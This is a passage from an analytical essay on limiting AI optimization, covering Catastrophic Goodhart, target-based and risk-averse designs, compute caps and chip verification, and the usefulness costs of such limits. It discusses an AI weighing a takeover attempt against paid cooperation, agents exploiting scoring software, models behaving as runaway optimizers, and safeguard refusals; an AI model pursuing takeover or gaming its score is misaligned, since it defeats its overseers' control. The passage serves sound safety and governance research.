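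Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whenever the scores have a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the scorer's errors, these policies are no better than the starting model in true quality. A rule that picks at random among answers above a very high threshold has the same weakness that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in strict selection. But if errors and quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

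Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, by scoring 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model and 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of divergence while raising the average score by only around 0.02 points.

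These results suggest that heavy tails caused little trouble in ordinary chat training at the time. They don't cover agents scored by software they might be able to tamper with, where a single exploit could score far higher than doing the task as intended. Kwa and colleagues also note that training may never find the worst policies, and that capping the score rules them out.

### Targets and risk aversion

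*Aspiration-based designs*, which researchers have worked on since 2023, give the system a target to hit instead of a threshold to exceed. If one action is expected to earn 20 points and another 80, a system with a target of 50 can choose between them with equal probability, which averages 50. Overshooting counts as a miss, so becoming a maximizer would usually defeat the purpose. One of Armstrong's readers had suggested something similar, a satisficer that aims for more than 8 but fewer than 11 expected paperclips. A target doesn't make the individual actions safe, though, since the 80-point action might be extreme. And a system that maximizes its chance of hitting the target is again trying to be as certain as possible, like the one that painted the car.

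Language models given a target don't necessarily keep to it. BioBlue, a set of tests from March 2025, gave models simplified tasks based on biology and economics, including some with a target level to maintain. It reported systematic failures in which the models behaved like runaway optimizers. Models have become much more capable since then, so these results may not apply to current ones.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes leaving maximization in place and making each additional dollar or unit of computing power worth less to the system than the last. It recommends aiming for roughly this measure of value, where w is the system's wealth and α its degree of risk aversion:

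u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Suppose an AI system values x dollars at 1 − e^(−αx), with α = 0.01, so no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. It estimates a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries to take over the world, and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. The takeover attempt is then worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Paid as a continuing wage, that is around 10 cents a day. A system that valued resources linearly would require more than half the universe to cooperate.

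A wide range of α values would work. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for very valuable work. If α were too large, the system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment it might not get. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training for this, because the workable range is wide and developers can easily tell which choices to reward.

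The method works only while the system thinks the promise is more likely to be kept than a rebellion is to succeed. A system that was almost sure of winning would still rebel. One reader worried that the method would prevent the early, failed rebellions that might have warned people in time. Forethought replied that a misaligned system could be paid to reveal itself, which would serve as a warning without the damage.

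Risk aversion also doesn't make a system mild in the way the pink car example requires. It discourages dangerous gambles, but the system still maximizes, so it would take any safe opportunity to make its payments slightly more certain. Developers would have to instill risk aversion through training, and it might not hold in situations very unlike that training.

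## What does a compute cap limit, and how long does it hold?

A compute cap sets a maximum number of arithmetic operations for training or running a model, whatever the model is for and however it chooses its actions. It is a cruder limit than quantilization or risk aversion, which developers have to build into a system. People outside the company may find it hard to tell whether they have.

### What the operations stand for

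A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training each of the small models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Running a finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Developers choose a model's size and data before training starts, so they can estimate training compute in advance. This is much of the reason compute appeals to regulators, since nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

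A compute cap limits operations, which do no harm in themselves. *Keep the Future Human* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and a model that only designs viral proteins might need a tiny fraction of the compute that a general chatbot needs and still be more dangerous.

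A compute total also doesn't show whether the operations went into broad training or into optimizing for a score. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁴ FLOP. One uses it all to train on varied text, while the other uses half on text and half on reinforcement learning against a single score. The second model is more likely to exploit flaws in its score. A cap stops both developers from going on to a larger model, so it mainly limits how capable a system that exploits its score can be. It doesn't stop either developer from optimizing too hard within the budget. Training the boat that circled a lagoon for points, for example, would have used far less compute than any threshold in this section.

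### A cap against runaway superintelligence

In the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed two caps that governments could adjust later. The total computation used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models that passed 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

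The compute total includes the final training run, data preparation, fine-tuning, and the training of any larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one. A developer therefore couldn't get around the cap by using a huge model to train a small one. But the total leaves out trial models that were trained and rejected. Picking the best of 1,024 trained models would add 10 bits of selection without adding to the chosen model's total.

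When Aguirre wrote, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster running at that speed would reach the total cap in about 116 days.

The speed cap addresses a separate worry, that even an obedient system could make decisions its owner has no time to understand. Aguirre compares a person in charge of superintelligent AI to the head of a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. But the cap's starting value is high enough that a model using a trillion parameters for each token could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies working together at 50 tokens a second each.

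Aguirre wants these caps to prevent AI from improving itself to a level far beyond human abilities. He doesn't expect them to prevent human-level general AI unless they are set quite low, and would use legal liability and regulation to prevent it.

### A cap meant to stop progress

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a limit a thousand times lower. They work at MIRI, where Taylor developed quantilizers. They want general AI to stop advancing until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement.

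| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Over 10²⁷ FLOP behind an output, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Reported or monitored | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or over 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Training above 10²² FLOP, which needs approval |
| Running existing models | Allowed below the caps | Allowed, with larger groups of chips in monitored facilities |
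| Research on better algorithms | Mostly unrestricted | Restricted where it advances general AI |

The ban would have covered training on a scale that was already common in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could have kept using both models, but nobody could have trained another on that scale. Even the small models from the filtering experiment would have needed approval.

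The limit is this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and the researchers think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The full version of their paper includes a draft treaty and describes many of the treaty's numbers as guesses that need further study.

### How inspectors would check

Both proposals take advantage of how few companies can make AI chips. According to Aguirre, ASML makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards.

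Aguirre would build much of the checking into the chips. Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign messages, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use signed messages in several ways:

- **Location.** Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers away.
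- **Connections.** A chip could refuse to link up with any chip that isn't on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metering.** A license could cover a certain number of operations, after which the chip would stop until the governor renewed it.
- **Speed.** The chips could prevent a model from running above a set rate.
- **Training records.** A developer could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model.

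Aguirre thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version, and notes that phone makers use similar ones to lock stolen phones. The governor would receive counts of operations but wouldn't need to see anyone's data or models.

Scher and colleagues are more doubtful. They describe remote checks as being at an early stage and point out that an owner could refuse to install an update. Under their plan, inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips and would need fewer inspections as on-chip mechanisms improved. This plan requires more access but depends much less on security features that a hostile government would try to break.

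Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Coalition countries would use sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even though newly made ones may soon outnumber them.

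Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their full speed, they could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A small hidden group of chips could therefore carry out training that requires approval, but couldn't practically carry out training that the agreement bans. That margin depends on how capable a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can be, which changes every year.

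### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that costs C today will fit under a cap L after

years = log(C/L) / log(r)

If an ability requires 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, C/L is 100. With r = 3, the ability fits under the cap after about 4.2 years, even if everyone follows the rules. By then, an ability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would require only 10²², which 16 H100s can provide in two weeks.

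| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10²⁶ ability fits under a 10²⁴ cap | Years until one H100 can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 | 15 |
| 2.5 times | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from image recognition. Aguirre cites it and accepts that if it also held for the most capable systems, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long. His cap leaves less room for efficiency gains than MIRI's because it started only slightly above the largest models. At a threefold rate, 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when he proposed the cap.

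Regulators could lower the cap each year to compensate, and both proposals allow for changes. But regulators would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try.

Cheaper hardware makes a cap even harder to enforce. A study that Aguirre cites found that the same performance cost about 30% less each year. If that continued, computing power worth $500,000 would cost about $84,000 five years later, so many more people could afford to exceed the same cap.

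### Is threefold a year still right?

Recent evidence suggests that threefold may be too slow, but it doesn't establish another number. Much of it concerns *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models released since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster.

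Loss can fall because developers use more compute or because they use it more efficiently. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. If only compute grew, and grew steadily, progress should therefore slow down, so the acceleration is some evidence of better algorithms.

A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues for a less dramatic explanation of the steep part of the curve. It claims that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing power at once. If so, the steep part mostly reflects that backlog, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

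The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data. Broader measures of ability don't show the same sudden break. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes METR's tentative explanation for this difference: models vary in how well they use longer outputs.

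A more direct estimate would compare the compute that old and new algorithms need for the same result. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, mentions rumors of tenfold gains a year and explains how companies probably calculate such figures. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company's 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the gain is about threefold.

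Under a cap, however, the company couldn't have moved to a larger training run. Many new algorithms help more at larger scales, so Davidson suggests comparing the two sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new ones at that scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold. A cap might therefore slightly slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Davidson guesses that the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and the scale hardly changes in that time.

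The 4.2-year figure is probably too high if research continues at its present speed. At the rumored tenfold rate, the cap would prevent the same ability for only two years.

### Getting more from a model after training

A training cap also becomes weaker when developers can improve a model's answers by running it for longer. The research organization Epoch AI tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the score started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies began doing more reinforcement learning. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

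Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures show similar pretraining results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from reasoning at run time. A cap on total training compute covers the later training but not the run-time reasoning. Best-of-N sampling from a permitted model, for example, needs no further training.

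Aguirre's total cap includes the compute used to produce an answer, but it hardly restricts reasoning. Generating a million tokens with a model that uses a trillion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one 500-millionth of the cap. His speed cap would limit how many copies could reason at once, but a slower system could still reach the same answer by running longer.

A strict limit on inference would involve far more surveillance than a limit on training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, which are hard to hide, but running one takes far fewer. Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, can hold DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters. Inspectors would have to watch a great many people's small computers, and might have to look at what those people were asking the models to do. Aguirre avoids most of this by setting the speed cap so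 high that only large clusters need checking, but that leaves small-scale reasoning unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues focus on training for this reason. They want to stop training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because governments would then have to control inference as well. Their agreement allows inference on existing models, so inspectors would need to tell it apart from training. That may be difficult with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it would in ordinary use, before each update to its weights.

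### Why the MIRI proposal restricts research

Aguirre's caps do not restrict most AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they argue that better algorithms would let AI keep advancing if only compute were limited.

They also worry about sudden advances, which are harder for regulators to foresee than steady improvement. A single discovery can bring several years' worth of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar advance in the use of inference or fine-tuning could make a cap obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs much less compute.

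As the table above shows, if restrictions slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the 10²⁴ cap would block a 10²⁶ ability for 25 years instead of four. A pause lasting decades therefore requires an almost complete halt to efficiency research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The rules would allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

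AI systems that can do research weaken this plan. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. If existing models can look for better algorithms, governments can't rely only on interviewing human researchers and would also have to check what people use those models for. Scher and colleagues had already warned that AI able to do a substantial part of AI development would require controls on inference. They said their plan would work if governments adopted it in 2025 but might not if they waited.

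Limits on computing power might still slow such research. Davidson thinks progress could be much slower if researchers couldn't scale up training, because some algorithms only prove useful at larger scales. He also notes that METR saw no bottlenecks ahead, which counts against this.

### The case against compute thresholds

Critics argue that a compute threshold misses small models in dangerous fields and models that reason for a long time, while restricting large models that might be harmless. It also becomes less effective over time, because the same limit permits more capability every year. Companies have a strong incentive to speed up this decline by raising capability without raising the compute that regulators count, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A developer just below the limit will look for better data, better algorithms and ways to move work from training to inference.

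Critics can also argue that the choice of cap is arbitrary. If nobody knows which abilities will appear at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, a government has no good way to choose between them. It could instead test what models can do and regulate the dangerous ones.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually accept much of these criticisms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them reasonable, but argues that thresholds make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, if imperfectly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat thresholds as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold gets closer attention, and other tests can then show whether it is dangerous.

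That is a good defense of reporting rules, such as Aguirre's at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a weaker defense of a ban. When a filter picks out a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on tests, whereas a ban prevents the model from being built at all. A ban therefore needs a different defense, and Scher and colleagues argue that tests come too late. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and a company that tests a finished model has already created something that others might steal or misuse. They accept that their limit will block some harmless models because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who considers that risk remote has little reason to accept such a low cap.

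The main alternative under discussion in late 2026 is a limit on pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. If better algorithms let a developer reach that loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply, whereas a compute cap would become ten times looser.

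Loss also has serious problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A cap on total training compute does count the operations used for reinforcement learning. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Saying what a particular loss means is harder, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

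Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that a developer could easily make its measured loss worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. He preferred compute caps, provided that they restrict AI research as well as the training of finished models. Otherwise companies would keep improving their algorithms under the cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for four years, a company released from a cap could return to its old scale of training and get results that would previously have required 81 times as much compute.

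## What does each limit cost in usefulness and competitiveness?

A limit on an AI system can make it worse at its job, prevent it from doing some jobs, or lead customers to switch to a rival without the limit. A translation system that has to answer within a second may write clumsier sentences than one that can take a minute. A programming agent without network access can't update a company's website, and if a competitor's agent can, the developer that imposed the restriction may lose the customer. If every competitor accepted the same limit, the customer would have no reason to switch, but the translations might still be clumsier and a person would still have to update the website.

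### Do general agents offer anything that services can't?

In 2019, Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value over a coordinated collection of services. If he is right, keeping each system narrow sacrifices very little usefulness. He reasoned that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every ability. New jobs keep appearing, but AI can help develop services for them, so the whole collection could do anything a general agent could. It would also be easier to check, because developers could test each part separately and have independent systems look for faults in each other's work.

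Drexler didn't expect this to stop anyone from building general agents. Very capable services would make such agents easier to build, and he thought people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want them built.

Three years before Drexler's report, Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favors agents. Branwen was criticizing the idea of "tool AI", which only provides information and leaves people to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. In Branwen's view, people really want to reach their destination without driving.

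Keeping a person in charge of every action also slows work by a larger factor as AI gets faster. Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write a program and a manager takes one hour to approve it. An AI system that writes the program in six minutes cuts the total from 11 hours to 1.1, and the manager's approval now takes 91% of that time. Dropping the approval would then make the process 11 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest step increasingly determines the speed of a process as the other steps improve.

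Branwen also doubted that human checks always help. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. The human players contributed a lot at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside tools to use should give better answers than one that can't. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. It also compares only what the two can achieve, leaving out the greater damage an agent can do when it is wrong. Branwen accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

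Drexler and Branwen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Drexler's services include agents with bounded jobs, so a programming agent that works for a day and then stops would count as one. Branwen argues mainly against stopping AI from acting, and doesn't show that anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals.

The market of 2025 and 2026 supports Branwen's view of the value of action. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now assesses models on simulated office projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, while the other models in the comparison scored about 18% to 21%. Even the website of a book that warns against developing superintelligence, If Anyone Builds It, concedes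 in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that making AI act independently makes business sense and that users want it.

Drexler's expectation that AI systems would be specialized has held up less well, but customers still mostly buy help with particular jobs. Limits on a system's subjects and actions therefore seem to reduce its usefulness and competitiveness substantially, while limits on how far its goals extend may reduce them much less.

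### Where specialists still win

A specialized model can take far less computation to run. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that only does Timoshenko beam analysis, a method for calculating how beams bend under load. A general model with 175 billion parameters, the paper's comparison, needs about 4,700 times as many operations per token.

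All of Mini-Enedina's outputs had the correct structure. Its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 1.08, where 1 means no uncertainty. These results show that it learned to reproduce this kind of analysis very closely, but they don't include a comparison with a general model on the same beams. A general agent could also run ordinary engineering software instead of working out the answer itself.

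Leitão Filho and colleagues conjecture that specialists have an advantage because of a trade-off between range and reliability:

R × C ≤ f(B)

Here C is the range of subjects a model covers, R is its accuracy within them, and f(B) is a ceiling that rises with the computing budget B. With a fixed budget, a model already at the ceiling would have to become less accurate to cover twice as many subjects. This is plausible for unrelated subjects, but much less so when learning one helps with another, as programming may help with mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the advantage depends on such links, and they haven't proved the conjecture.

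Specialized systems have mixed results on real tasks. The specialist engine in the chess experiment that Maier and colleagues cite was too strong for reasoning models such as o3. Leitão Filho and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, a weather model that outperformed traditional forecasting systems. But in Anthropic's virus test, general models beat models built specifically for proteins.

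Specialist models seem to have the best chance when a job has a fixed form, plenty of training data and checkable answers. Their low running costs matter more if the job also comes up millions of times. General models have the advantage when the work changes often or draws on several subjects, as a lot of office work does.

### When nobody can build the narrow tool

Public services may have good reasons to accept somewhat less capable tools. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that a police force use a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the force has the data, methods and expertise to build it. It also recommends that a force choosing a general model instead record why no narrow tool would do.

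They argue that some of the work that makes a narrow tool expensive also makes it safer. Its developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors, which lets them check whether the tool makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. A police force can put a general model to a new use by writing a prompt, and nobody has to do this work first.

Relins and Birks accept that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable. The training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. A tool that estimates whether two photographs show the same person has a clear right answer to learn from, but a tool that summarizes a complicated domestic abuse case doesn't, because two good summaries can differ in almost every sentence.

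They also doubt that a human check makes up for this. To find out whether a summary omits something important, an officer would have to read the original documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A quick check would still save time but might miss the omission. They therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers can measure how these models behave in policing.

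The contrast between narrow and general models is probably overstated. If a police force uses a general model only to sort reports into ten categories, it can test the model on thousands of reports that officers have already sorted, much as it would test a narrow tool. Relins and Birks would still count this as a general system, and the supplier might change the model after the test. But errors are hard to measure largely because answers are open-ended, so limiting a general model to a fixed set of answers could recover some of the benefits of a narrow tool.

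### What it costs to block subjects

Blocking certain subjects in a general model makes it slightly less useful to most users and much less useful to a few. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5's safeguards sent 9% of the questions on two tests of knowledge and reasoning to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 still ranked at or near the top when the weaker model's answers counted towards its score. Its standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. That is roughly the situation of a biologist whose questions regularly trigger the safeguards, while someone planning a holiday may never notice them.

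The monitoring that supports these safeguards can drive customers away too. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified ARC-AGI reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions. A law firm or hospital with confidential records might avoid the model for the same reason.

### What less search gives up

Developers already sell limits on run-time search as a way to save money. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes a setting that lets customers choose how much effort the model puts into a task, introduced as businesses grew worried about their AI bills. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives the results at each setting on an index that combines ten tests:

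| Opus 5 effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | $1.10 | – |
| Medium | 45 | $2.19 | $0.18 |
| High | 48 | $3.61 | $0.47 |
| Extra high | 50 | $4.88 | $0.64 |
| Maximum | 51 | $5.86 | $0.98 |

A customer who stops at high effort loses three points but pays 38% less. The last point costs more than five times as much as each point between low and medium effort.

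GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern for time. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which uses a newer version of the index, going from low to medium effort raised the score from 43 to 52 and added 3.5 minutes per task. Going from extra high to maximum effort raised the score only from 55 to 57 but doubled the time per task from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes.

Limiting search seems to reduce usefulness more on long projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test of extended office work with chess-style ratings. Opus 5 scored 1720 at maximum effort and 1470 at medium. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 250-point advantage wins about four times out of five. High effort was a reasonable compromise, since it cost $10.41 per task instead of $17.79 and still beat Fable 5.

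Limiting a model's effort can even increase the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test in which the model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. On the standard setup, a full run at medium effort scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, while one at maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. Presumably, the model wasted far fewer moves because it thought more about each one.

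In a second setup, the software kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The model then scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", and 98.6% at maximum. These changes therefore improved performance far more than extra effort did, so a cap on effort might reduce capability very little and provide correspondingly little protection.

Better training can also make up for less search. Fable 5.1 scored 51 at high effort, at $3.91 per task. Opus 5 reached the same score only at maximum effort, at $5.86 per task. If a rule limited only run-time search, developers could recover much of the lost performance by training stronger models.

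These results don't show how much other limits on optimization would reduce usefulness. With a quantilizer, the loss would be greater on ambitious tasks, because it rarely chooses plans that people almost never produce. A cap on training compute would prevent some models from existing, so nobody could measure what they would have achieved.

### Jobs that don't need the strongest model

Many everyday jobs, such as shortening an email or finding a date in a contract, don't need the strongest model available, so a limit that affects only the strongest models would make almost no difference to users doing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on one index, at double the price. Such a small gain at that price suggests that many customers could do without it.

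The gap between expensive and cheap models is much wider. On a set of business tests, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Fable 5 led by 12 points. If, as a simplification, that means 12 more successes per 100 tasks, using Fable 5 for all 100 would cost an extra $345, or about $29 per additional success. That would be a waste for most emails but a bargain for a contract in which one mistake could cost $10,000.

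Limiting the strongest models therefore reduces their usefulness mainly for the hardest and most valuable work. This loss can be hard to see in an average score. A model that does slightly better on a broad index may be the only one that can find a particular proof or drug candidate, and losing that result could matter more than a small decline in the quality of a million emails.

### Choosing a system for one job

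A hypothetical insurer that receives a million letters a year and has to send each one to the right department could use either approach. It could have engineers train a small classifier on letters staff have already sorted, and keep improving it until its accuracy stops rising. Or it could use a general model at low effort, with written instructions and hardly any extra training.

Suppose the classifier costs $200,000 to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, and gets 97% of letters right at a cost of 0.1 cents each. The general model costs $20,000 to set up and gets 95% right at 4 cents each. Every misdirected letter costs the insurer $5 in staff time. Over three years, the costs are:

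| | Narrow, heavily optimized | Broad, lightly optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and maintenance | $350,000 | $20,000 |
| Running the system | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Misdirected letters | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Total | $803,000 | $890,000 |

The classifier is cheaper because the insurer receives so many letters. The general model would be cheaper below about 790,000 a year. Running the general model at higher effort might not help. If that raised its accuracy to 96.5% but its cost to 13 cents a letter, the total cost would be $935,000.

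Changes to the job can also reverse the result. If the insurer reorganizes its departments twice and must spend $60,000 each time to retrain the classifier, the narrow system's total rises to $923,000. Staff may only have to edit the general model's instructions.

Heavy optimization is also fairly safe here, because the classifier can only choose a department and its score closely matches what the insurer wants.

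### Who pays for the limit

If only one company limits its models, that company bears most of the resulting loss in usefulness and competitiveness. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 58 points on low effort and 66 at maximum, using an earlier version of its index. At maximum effort, its predecessor Fable 5 scored 62, and the best models from OpenAI and xAI scored 61. If Anthropic had offered Fable 5.1 only at low effort, it would have ranked below all of these models.

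Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra equaled Fable 5.1's top score at about 40% of the cost per task, so customers had an alternative. A company that gives up performance can therefore lose business without making the world much safer, because its customers may switch to a rival's unrestricted system. Limits that customers value are an exception. For example, a bank may pay more for an agent that can't move money.

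When one country imposes a limit, its developers lose ground to foreign ones, and its residents either do without the strongest systems or find a way to use those from abroad. The country also remains exposed to accidents and attacks that start elsewhere. Military competition makes governments especially reluctant to accept these disadvantages. Branwen noted that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and also saw signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality.

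If every developer accepts the limit, none falls behind the others, and they may even save money. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both accept a limit, and $8 billion if neither does, because they spend more trying to outdo each other. If only one breaks the limit, it earns $13 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Both prefer a shared limit to none, but each earns more by breaking it, whatever the other does. Complying is the better choice in every case only if the penalty for breaking the limit is more than $4 billion.

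Limiting a model's capabilities means that the public gets some benefits later or not at all. The loss may fall very heavily on a patient whose treatment depends on a discovery that only a stronger model could make, while everyone shares the reduction in risk.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think the problem lies in the wider economy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that competition, profit and speed work against safety, and that an economy devoted to endless growth will tend to produce AI that also pursues growth. They propose replacing optimization with satisficing, capping resource use and favoring tool-like systems over agents.

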